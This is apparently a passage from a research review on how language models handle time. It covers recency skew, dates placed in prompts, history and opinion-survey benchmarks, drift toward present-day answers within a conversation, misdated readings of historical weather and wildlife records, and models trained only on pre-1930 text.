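Frequency probably explains the difference. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages naming a team's coach from 2015 to 2021 and 100 naming the coach who took over in 2022. A model that matches those frequencies will answer an undated question with the old coach ten times in eleven. Suppose the same corpus contains only 50 sentences beginning "In 2023 there", of which 35 continue with "is", "are" or "will". The model will still treat 2023 as present or future, because its choice of tense depends on the share of each tense among the verbs that follow a year, not on how often the year appears. This explanation also fits the year counts in OLMo 2's corpora, which peak long before the cutoff.

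If frequency causes the lag, the lag should have a limit. Passages about 2015 may outnumber those about 2023 and also greatly outnumber those about 1900. The same model could then name a team's previous coach and take its figure for a healthy fish stock from far too recent a year. Nobody seems to have tested for both errors in one experiment, and the number of passages about a subject may follow a different pattern from the number about a year.

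### Today's date in the prompt

Many assistants receive the date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) covers six chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the form a model expects, and all six insert a date. Five read it from the computer's clock. The Llama 3.1 template gives 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date, so the model may receive a date that is years old.

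A model may change its answer when the date in its prompt changes without having adopted the new date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) set the system prompt's date to each day of 2024 and asked questions whose answers don't depend on time. Accuracy still differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates on multiple-choice questions, and by up to 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better, and rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size. A test that changes the date therefore needs time-independent questions as a control.

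The most thorough test with questions that depend on time uses Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province certain places belong to. At least 20 had learned about the change, in that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation. But when the question gave an old address and no date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11 per cent of answers.

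Putting a recent date in the question ("as of" a given month) raised this to 100 per cent for six of the 20, though two stayed at 20 per cent or below. Putting the date in the system prompt was much less effective. With reasoning switched off, so that models answered without working through intermediate steps, 10 of 12 models given today's date in the system prompt still named only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. With reasoning on, "as of" in the question eliminated such answers for seven of eight models. Offering a tool that looks up the date didn't help much either, since five of six models without reasoning never used it.

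Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may give the model the current date, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. This explanation is reasonable, because a system prompt that gives the date as December 2026 doesn't indicate which of the model's facts have expired. The model would have to recall that something changed, determine that the change came before that date, and replace the more familiar answer.

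Newer models may do better. Of the nine Claude models with knowledge of the reform, the recent Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone in about half their answers to undated questions, while the others did so in 10 per cent or less. Models are also more likely to give the old province when the question uses an old address. When the question used a ward's new name, Opus 5.5 usually put the new province first, whereas DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of names that had existed before the reform. The date-placement results come from single runs on 80 addresses, and Phan and Nguyen planned those tests after seeing earlier results.

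Adding a date to the question also caused some new errors. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some places to a neighbouring province, even though the correct province had kept its name. A model asked about an earlier period might similarly report a change that never happened, so tests of baselines should include conditions that stayed the same.

Telling models to use an earlier cutoff has also had limited success. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether a model given this instruction would answer as if a later event hadn't happened. The questions asked about something the event had changed, without mentioning the event itself. According to Phan and Nguyen, models without reasoning suppressed their knowledge of the change in only about 19 per cent of cases.

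### What an assumed year leaves out

None of these tests measures knowledge of the more distant past. The Wikipedia versions begin in 2016, and TAQA's answers begin in 2000. The tense test can use any year, but a model can correctly continue "In 1850 there" with "were" without knowing anything about 1850.

One study does cover several centuries. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to rate years as more alike the further they were from a reference point near the present. For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the researchers modelled the distance as

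d(i, j) = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |.

With R set at 2025, the formula puts 2010 and 2020 about thirteen times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. Separate, rougher estimates of the reference point ranged from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers influence these estimates. They used 2025 for every model in their main analysis.

The ratings concern bare years, and shared digits explained part of the pattern, so the results don't show that models see the distant past as one undifferentiated period. A person might also call 1900 and 1910 similar while knowing a good deal about how a fishery changed between them.

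## How models answer questions about the past and read old records

History tests measure a model's knowledge of the past more directly than its verb tenses do. Researchers have also asked models questions about earlier times, to see whether they wrongly give today's answer, and have given them old documents to interpret. These tests can help show whether a model treats the present as the default or judges old evidence by present-day expectations.

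### What models know about earlier periods

In the broadest test of language models' knowledge of history, models scored higher on older periods. If recency skew mainly left them ignorant of distant times, their scores should have been lowest for the oldest periods. For this test, described in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from 36,000 facts about more than 600 past societies, taken from Seshat, a databank that researchers have been building since 2011. Models had to choose whether a certain feature, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a society in a given period. "Inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

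Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. They calculated the share of correct answers in each of the four categories and averaged the results, so guessing or always giving the most common answer would score 25 per cent. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 46 per cent.

| Period | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
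| 1500–1000 BCE | 52.5% | 48.3% | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| 0–500 CE | 45.5% | 46.3% | 42.3% | 40.2% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 43.8% | 43.0% | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% | 39.7% | 36.5% | 35.5% |

Models may do better on questions about the Neolithic than on those about the eighteenth century because the early questions are easier. It would be surprising if models knew more about the earlier period. No society had writing in 7000 BCE, so a model can answer many questions about that time without knowing anything about the particular society. By 1700, neighbouring states differed in their courts, taxes and armies. Hauser and colleagues similarly suggest that models cope well with the limited knowledge of early periods but struggle with the complexity of later ones.

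The scoring may also favour the earliest periods. For 10,000 to 8000 BCE, two models scored exactly 33.3 per cent, which is what a model would get by repeating one answer if only three of the four categories occurred. Guessing would then score more than 25 per cent. The choice between "present" and "inferred present" also depends on the surviving evidence, not on how people lived. When Hauser and colleagues merged these categories, the best score was 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

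For baselines, the direction of a model's errors matters more than their number. A model that projects modern conditions onto the past would too often answer that past societies had features such as courts and professional officials. An accuracy score can't distinguish this error from wrongly answering that they were absent.

The models in this test are more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a database entry with results for individual questions, lists seven models, with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4-Turbo at the top.

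Newer models do very well on school history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models Poland's school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 per cent, while students averaged 44.1 per cent. The models again scored near the maximum on antiquity and differed most on the twentieth century, especially on communist Poland. The subject probably matters more than the date, since six of the eight models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points. The exam papers and official answers are online, so some models may have trained on them.

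One type of mistake in these examinations matters for reading old records. A question from 2024 asked models to put sources in chronological order. Six of the eight failed on every attempt because they ordered the texts by what they described and ignored the circumstances in which the authors wrote. This confuses the period a document describes with the date it was written. A model that made the same mistake with a memoir written in 1900 about fishing in 1850 could assign the catches to the wrong half-century.

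High exam scores may not carry over to harder historical work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history tests and found that scores collapsed when the questions were unlikely to be in the training text, covered the whole world or required a written answer. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), even the best of 18 models struggled with 400 research-level questions on China's imperial examinations, which span eight dynasties. Models still lack historical knowledge, but the gaps don't simply grow with distance from the present. These tests mostly cover events, institutions and sources, so they give little evidence of whether a model knows what an ordinary household or harvest was like.

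### Opinion surveys from past decades

Opinion surveys come closer to the idea of normal conditions. Pollsters have asked people in the same countries the same questions for decades, so researchers can compare a model's answers with a documented trend.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used two international surveys to assemble 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries. Each pair gives one country's answers to one question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The researchers named the country and year and asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, what percentage of people chose each option.

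They measured the difference between two sets of answers with the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far responses would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. For a question with K ordered options,

W = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ |F_old(k) − F_new(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who thought army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 per cent in 1996 to 38.9 per cent in 2018. The cumulative shares for the four options differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points, so W is about 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test that asked only for the most common answer would have missed the change.

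To reduce the effect of missing knowledge, Saha and colleagues first asked each question without a year. For each model, they kept the three-quarters of question-country pairs where this answer best matched at least one survey, then looked at those where opinion had changed at least moderately. In 80 to 87 per cent of these, depending on the model, the model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same survey. Each prediction was closer to the survey for its own year in only 9 to 15 per cent.

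These figures may exaggerate how little the models responded to the year, because a constant error can look like insensitivity to time. Suppose that support for a policy rose from 40 to 50 per cent, and a model gives 48 per cent for the earlier year and 58 for the later one. The model has the size of the change right, but both answers are closer to 50 than to 40. However, Saha and colleagues also compared the size of the changes, and found that for larger shifts in opinion the models usually got the direction right but underestimated how far opinion had moved. Naming the year also did little overall to bring predictions closer to the surveys.

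The 80 to 87 per cent figure includes both pairs where the two predictions resembled the later survey and pairs where they resembled the earlier one. It is therefore evidence that models understate change, but not that they make the past look like the present.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested more directly which period a model's answers resemble. They compared answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the World Values Survey's results for 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. They combined ten survey questions into two scores for each country, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. They asked the models about each country without naming a year, and again for each year in which the survey took place.

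The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed position, though several years behind it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had reached a similar result. According to Daryani and colleagues, it found that in the five countries whose opinions the models reproduced well, the models' answers best matched the latest survey. An undated question about a country's values is most naturally read as being about the present, so an answer that reflects recent values isn't a mistake.

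Daryani and colleagues found that, when asked about named years, the models reproduced only part of the change that had occurred and rarely reproduced reversals, where a country had moved in one direction and then back. The models also showed change in countries where there had been little. A model that only projected the present backward would show no change anywhere, so these models may have relied partly on a general account of modernisation, in which every society used to be more traditional. That account could make their estimates of the past wrong in either direction, understating change in one country and overstating it in another.

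Earlier work was more favourable to simulated surveys. In *Chrono-Sampling*, Tamaki and Littvay (2024) instructed models to use only knowledge from a given period, gave them backstories for imaginary respondents, and compared their answers with American election surveys going back to the Reagan era. The simulated answers reproduced relationships in the real ones, particularly how people's views of the economy shifted with political and economic conditions. But a model can reproduce these relationships and still be wrong about how many people held each view, which is what matters for a baseline.

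Supplying a model with real answers from the past works much better than asking it to generate them. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used a language model only to represent the wording of survey questions. They trained a separate network on answers that 68,846 Americans gave to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, then had it predict answers for years they had left out. Given one person who agreed with a statement and one who disagreed, the network rated the first as more likely to agree 86.2 per cent of the time. For years before a question first appeared in the training data, the figure was 84.2 per cent.

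These predictions depended most on the wording of the question, then on information about the respondent, and little on the survey year. Scrambling the question information lowered the ranking score from 0.857 to 0.509, close to chance. Scrambling the respondent information lowered it to 0.720, and scrambling the year lowered it only to 0.849. Each respondent took part in a single survey, so their other answers already contained information about the period. A chatbot user who asks about opinion in 1975 normally provides no comparable information.

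For most of history there are no polls to check models' answers against, so *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as a type of writer from a stated time and place would, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". It evaluates the answers for accuracy and social perspective as well as style.

### Whether a model keeps to the period under discussion

People rarely repeat the year in every question. Someone who asks who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2012 might next ask who the deputy was, still meaning 2012. A model that names today's deputy has answered for the wrong year.

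Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, tested for this with ChronoScope, a collection of 1,469,628 question chains generated automatically from the public database Wikidata. The first question in each chain names a date. Later questions may leave out the date, move to a related person or place, or name a new year. The researchers told the models to assume the same period unless a question changed it, and scored only the answers to follow-up questions.

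Their measure of drift uses only follow-ups where the present-day answer is known and differs from the correct one:

drift = present-day answers given ÷ follow-ups where the two answers differ.

They ran the test in three ways. The model saw the earlier questions with correct answers, the earlier questions with its own answers, or only the current question. The table shows results for seven of the nine models.

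| Model | Accuracy with correct history | Drift with correct history | Drift with its own answers | Drift with the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 19.7% | 25.4% | 32.8% |
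| ChatGPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 22.6% | 28.4% | 34.6% |

The last column is useful as a measure of which period the models assume by default. It isn't an error rate, because a model that sees only "Who is the deputy prime minister?" has no reason to think of 2012, and today's answer is the sensible one. For the three proprietary models at the bottom of the table, adding the correct history of earlier questions and answers lowered drift by 35 to 44 per cent. The history therefore helped these models answer for the right period, but they often still answered for the wrong one.

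Including the conversation history increased drift in the open-weight models, probably because many follow-ups refer to their subject only as "it" or "they", and a model given the question alone can't identify that subject. These unclear references also make it hard to explain how the proprietary models matched the present-day answer so often without the history.

Atri and colleagues describe drift toward the present as the dominant error, but their figures don't clearly support this. With the correct history, Qwen 2.5 7B got 69 per cent of all follow-ups wrong, yet it gave the present-day answer to only 4.2 per cent of the follow-ups where that mistake was possible. They also report that models with better factual knowledge tend to drift more, and suggest that stronger knowledge of the present is harder to override. A simpler explanation is that a model can give the present-day answer only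 if it knows that answer.

Qwen's results for different types of chain suggest that failing to carry the period over between questions wasn't its main problem. When it had to carry a year over from the opening question, it answered 40.9 per cent of follow-ups correctly and drifted on 7.8 per cent. When the follow-up named a new year, accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent and drift rose to 18.7 per cent, even though there was no year to carry over. The model may not have learned the earlier fact, or it may have learned both facts and given the later one. Many of the facts are obscure, such as which university employed a particular scientist in 2005.

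Some of the answers that ChronoScope counts as correct are doubtful, because the program that built it treated any fact with no recorded end date as still true. One sample chain therefore gives the Nazi Party, which was dissolved in 1945, as a politician's party in 2022. A model that rejected this answer because the party no longer existed would lose a point.

The gap between past and present is also often short. The database copies date from 2022 to 2025, and many of the sample chains begin in 2022, although others go back to the 1970s. Several of the models are old, and none is close to the current state of the art. Still, the three proprietary models drifted despite the instruction to keep to the period, which is reasonable evidence that a model can slip toward a later state during a conversation. It doesn't show how often current models do so, or whether they would with a slow trend such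 as falling catches.

### Weather records from five centuries

To test whether a model misreads old evidence, researchers need documents that experts have already interpreted. Climate historians have such a collection for Germany, made up of chronicles, diaries and newspapers. They use these to score each month's temperature on the Pfister index, which runs from −3 (extremely cold) to +3 (extremely warm), with 0 as normal for the place.

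Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, gave six models 702 passages dating from 1500 to 2000 and asked for a score on this scale. They calculated the error by subtracting the experts' score from the model's, so a positive error means the model rated the month warmer than the experts did. The table gives the average error for four of the models.

| Period | Passages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
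|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 60 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.48 | −0.68 |
| 1600–1699 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| 1700–1799 | 60 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | 60 | +0.46 | +0.30 | +0.35 | −0.02 |
| 1850–1899 | 60 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.26 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | 253 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | 149 | +0.81 | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.52 |

All six models' ratings of passages from before 1800 were too cold on average. The errors shifted warmer as the passages became more recent, by between 0.13 points per century for Claude and 0.34 for Gemini. Each trend alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models all read the same passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six tests on separate collections would be.

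The date of a passage explains only 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the errors, because individual scores were often far off for other reasons. The experts scored January 1942 at −3, but Gemini gave +2.5 for a report of an ice jam that month. Ice jams form when river ice breaks up, so the passage may have read like an account of a thaw.

Even a small systematic error can matter a great deal to a climate historian, because averaging hundreds of passages from each century removes most of the random error but not the systematic part. Gemini's error of 0.34 points a century would add about 1.7 points of false warming between 1500 and 2000, on a scale six points wide. Claude's would add about 0.65 points.

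Creanga and Dinu considered two explanations. A model might infer when a passage was written and adjust its score for the climate of that time, or it might apply present-day expectations regardless of the date. To distinguish the two, they replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, removed phrases such as "Anno Domini", and repeated the test with four models.

| Model | Trend with dates (points a century) | Trend without dates |
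|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.344 | +0.354 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.272 | +0.269 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | +0.250 | +0.303 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.129 | +0.124 |

The trend hardly changed, and Creanga and Dinu conclude that the models probably apply a present-day expectation. The result shows that explicit dates didn't cause the trend, but it is much weaker evidence for their explanation. If a model applied the same expectation to every passage, it should shift all its scores by about the same amount, and the errors wouldn't grow warmer over time. The trend must come from something that varies with the period.

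The passages still contained plenty of clues to their age. They use old-fashioned spellings, such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow), and Creanga and Dinu note that two-digit years and the standard layout of nineteenth- and twentieth-century weather reports also remained. A model could use any of these clues to infer the period and adjust its score. Removing the dates was supposed to rule out that explanation.

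A present-day idea of normal could also have the opposite effect. Germany is warmer now than it was in 1600, so a month that was ordinary then would be cold by today's standards. A model that judged it against today's climate should give a score below zero. That fits the cold errors before 1800, and it would clearly mean the models were interpreting old records by present expectations. But it doesn't explain why the models judged the early twentieth century too warm, since that period was also cooler than today.

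A model that has learned that the world has warmed could give later passages higher scores, but only if it can identify which passages are later. The effect should also be largest for the most recent text, but the average error of all six models became less warm after 1950.

Some of the change after 1900 may come from how Creanga and Dinu chose the passages. For the years before 1900, they took equal numbers of cold, normal and warm months. For the twentieth century, they reused an existing set without this balance. A model that avoids extreme scores will judge cold months too warm and warm months too cold, so its average error depends on the mix of months. The sampling can't explain the whole trend, because every model's errors shifted 0.6 to 1.0 points warmer between the sixteenth century and the late nineteenth, when the sample was balanced.

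Much of that rise came around 1800, so it looks more like a step than a steady trend. With only 60 passages in each period, the timing is uncertain. If there was a step, a change in the collection, such as newspapers replacing chronicles, might explain it better than a change in the climate. Creanga and Dinu also suggest that the meaning of weather words may have shifted, so that a "severe" frost in 1550 was not the same as one in 1950. They recommend giving the task to human readers, who might make the same errors. Modernising the spelling of the old passages, or attaching false dates to them, would also help show whether spelling or dates affect the scores.

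Worked examples in the prompt brought Gemini's scores closer to the experts'. Without examples, its scores for passages after 1900 correlated at 0.32 with the experts' and were off by 1.72 points on average. Three examples chosen at random reduced the average error to 1.50, and five reduced it to 1.46. Three examples worded like the passage being scored reduced it to 1.44 and raised the correlation to 0.41. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests with examples used 502 passages and the test without them used 402.

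Even with examples, Gemini's average error was larger than that of a simple statistical method based on word counts, which had an error of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.32. But average error is a poor guide to how well a model understands the passages. A small model pretrained on historical German had an error of only 0.88, although its scores had almost no relation to the experts'. It presumably kept its guesses near the middle of the scale. The tests with examples used only passages from after 1900, so they don't show whether examples reduce the false warming between 1500 and 2000.

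The study is therefore good evidence that models can add a false trend when they convert old records into numbers, but only suggestive evidence that a present-day idea of normal causes the trend.

### How common animals were in 1845

The survey of Bavarian foresters offers a similar test for wildlife. Haider and colleagues wanted to convert the foresters' 2,555 distinct replies into quantities. For four species (roe deer, otter, beaver and capercaillie, a large grouse), a human annotator sorted the replies into seven classes from "extinct" to "abundant". GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 then did the same without being given any examples.

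GPT-4 put 70 per cent of the replies in the right class and DeepSeek-V3 66 per cent. GPT-4 leaned toward the "rare" classes and was worse at recognising when a species was common. This bias would be expected if information about the later history of the beaver or the capercaillie made GPT-4 less likely to class them as common. But it could also come from how GPT-4 interprets old-fashioned German understatement, and Haider and colleagues didn't test for a cause. One could check by replacing the name of a declining species with that of a thriving one and leaving the rest of the reply unchanged.

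The models did better when they only had to compare replies. Haider and colleagues showed them four at a time and asked which described the most animals and which the fewest. Each reply appeared in eight such sets, and its score was

s = (times chosen as most − times chosen as fewest) ÷ 8.

A reply chosen three times as reporting the most animals and once as reporting the fewest would score 0.25. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. A reply describing ducks that covered the Isar in swarms scored 1.00, and one describing a lynx that very rarely crossed over from Tyrol scored 0.12.

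On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people making these choices agreed at 0.43 on average. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people at the same level, and GPT-4 at 0.41. Comparing replies is useful for baselines because the model only has to judge which of several foresters, all writing in 1845, described more otters, without deciding how many count as "common". But the scores are relative to the other replies, so they can't show by themselves how otter numbers in 1845 compare with today's.

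The method also loses some of the most important information about earlier conditions. When Haider and colleagues built the scale, they left out replies saying that a species was absent, and the model couldn't represent extinction properly. An owl that didn't nest in a district and a wolf that no longer occurred there both count as zero, although only the wolf's entry records a loss.

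## Models trained only on old text

The researchers who gave GPT-4 the Bavarian foresters' replies couldn't tell whether information about the beaver's later history had affected how it interpreted them. A model trained only on text from before 1845 would have no such information. Several groups have now trained models only on old text, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1946. These models are the closest thing to an experiment in which researchers change the training text and observe what the model treats as normal.

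A model trained only on old text has learned almost nothing about the present, so it can't choose between old conditions and recent ones as an ordinary chatbot can. Testing it can still show how much the training text determines the answer to a question that doesn't specify a date.

### Whether a modern model can write from the past

One reason to train a model only on old text is that a modern model may not be able to fully adopt an earlier viewpoint on request. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who can't forget the war that followed.

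In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. GPT-4o received the date and either one or twenty examples. GPT-1914, a small, 774-million-parameter model, was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The researchers trained a classifier on dated American English to estimate when each continuation was written, then compared these estimates with those for real passages. A score of 0 means the two sets of estimated dates have the same distribution.

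| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o with twenty examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century writing, and more examples didn't help. Fine-tuning worked as well as training only on period text, but the classifier used to judge the continuations probably relies on coarse features of style, so a passage could pass and still contain modern facts or attitudes.

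For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently around 1914. One encyclopedia entry placed Alsace in Germany. A description from 1913 gave the moon a richly coloured sunrise, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. Three experts judged 48 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 80 per cent of those from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. The experts disagreed about one answer in five and found the task difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to suit 1914.

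Other experts then saw three model answers beside the real passage and tried to pick out the real one. They chose it 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on period text. However, they left GPT-1914 out of both human tests, so the results show that fine-tuning fell short but not that pretraining on period text would have done better.

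Newer models imitate period style much more closely. *Chronologic*, a later test from a team that includes the same three researchers, compares the estimated date of each answer with those of real passages of similar length and age. On average, GPT-4o's answers seemed 79 years too modern, and GPT-6 Astra's only four.

Some anachronisms are too subtle for most readers to notice. A modern model might call the heart's contraction the "primary driver" of blood flow. Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960, and an 1888 textbook called the heartbeat the "real cause". Recent models also exaggerate how different the past was, adding "thee" and "thou" to nineteenth-century dialogue where the words don't belong and making female characters too pious. Such models could also overstate how much ordinary conditions have changed.

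### Keeping later text out

A period-trained model is a fair test only if its training text stops at the cutoff. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on their collection of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

Post-training could bring the present back in, because the usual example conversations contain modern words and assumptions. Luo and colleagues therefore built each example answer from a passage p written before 1913, and accepted the answer y only if

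words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A,

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A checking program rejected every other answer. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them for later knowledge. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote the questions for 287,860 more. The rule keeps out modern words, but a modern model still helped to select the examples, so some modern preferences could remain.

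To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising each model found the descriptions:

bits per byte = total loss on the description ÷ (ln 2 × its length in bytes).

TypewriterLM's average surprise score was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, had similar scores for events from every period, with slightly lower scores for recent ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of modern text in its training. The difference is a small, direct sign of recency skew, although it concerns famous events rather than ordinary conditions.

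Two post-trained versions of TypewriterLM were also asked about 1,744 of the events. The better version gave the right year and some further correct detail for 6.2 per cent of events before the cutoff, but for only one of the 1,168 later events. The low result for later events partly reflects poor recall. If the model recalls leaked events as rarely as it recalls events before the cutoff, one correct answer suggests that its training text covers about 1.4 per cent of the later events. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single answer.

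Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to library records that date a series by its first volume. For example, an annual report on American mineral resources began in 1882, but a later volume mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. Talkie, a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, has similar leaks. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

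Asking a model about later events can't detect every leak of later text that affects its picture of normal conditions. A stray page from 1955 could give a model a later period's idea of a normal family without naming any event. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values are hard to detect this way.

### What the models treat as ordinary

The most systematic evidence about everyday life comes from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. Luo and colleagues kept scenes of cooking, fishing, animal care, family life and other subjects that didn't depend on modern knowledge. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of them to be set before 1800, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

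| Model | Training text ends | Correct, modern scenes | Correct, rewritten scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |

The modern models did worse on the rewritten scenes, while GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM did better. Talkie's small gain could be due to chance. A model therefore predicts daily life better when the scene resembles its training text. However, the rewriting changed the wording and the household details together, and Luo and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to language style. The period wording was also a modern model's imitation of old prose.

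Other evidence comes from individual answers, which show what such models can do but not how often they do it. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words, without naming a year. It described a passenger train as travelling at twenty to forty miles an hour. It defined a coach as a two-wheeled vehicle "drawn by two horses", although real coaches had four wheels. Both answers are in the present tense and treat transport from the period of the training text as normal.

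Only some of TypewriterLM's answers came from the end of that period. It gave industrial meanings for "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", but older ones for the other five words, including "coach" and "stamp". Railway carriages were common by 1913, but the model still gave the horse-drawn meaning of "coach". Its default seems to vary by word, as would be expected if it depended on how often each sense appears in the corpus.

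Talkie has given similar answers about government. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) reports one answer that named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current American president, and another that named Herbert Hoover, who was president in 1930. When Breen asked 100 separate copies of the model what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff.

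Post-training may explain this early date. Talkie learned to converse partly from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, one of them from 1859. Breen argues that the base model has plenty of information about the 1920s, but the manuals gave the chat version a Victorian manner. This fits the OLMo 2 experiments, in which the years in the post-training examples largely determined the year the model stated. Breen didn't test the explanation by changing the manuals.

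Talkie's writing style errs in the other direction. When *Chronologic* specified a date, the post-trained version's answers seemed 12.6 years too late on average, and the base model's seemed 30.2 years too late. The researchers suggest that Talkie's training text is weighted toward later decades because publishers issued more books over time, which, if so, would be recency skew within an old corpus.

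In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences on twelve contested moral subjects. Its completions described the death penalty for murder as justifiable, marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", and spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". GPT-5.5 gave the opposite answer on ten of the twelve subjects.

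These examples are also selected. The researchers sampled about 25 answers to each question and picked one, usually from the side Talkie took most often. Its answers on spanking were divided. The researchers compared eight of Talkie's positions with the oldest available Gallup polls, and five matched the majority view. The earliest of those polls dates from the mid-1930s, so none measures opinion from the period the training text covers. The answers also concern what people should do, and a model could approve of spanking without having learned how common it was.

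### Why the two scores in *Chronologic* disagree

*Chronologic* has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes its source, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Depending on the question, the model has to fill a gap in a passage, write a passage or a line of dialogue, supply a fact, or solve a problem. A few questions have no correct answer for the period. For example, a model answering from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook should reply that it lacks the information when asked about an aerial that didn't exist until the 1940s.

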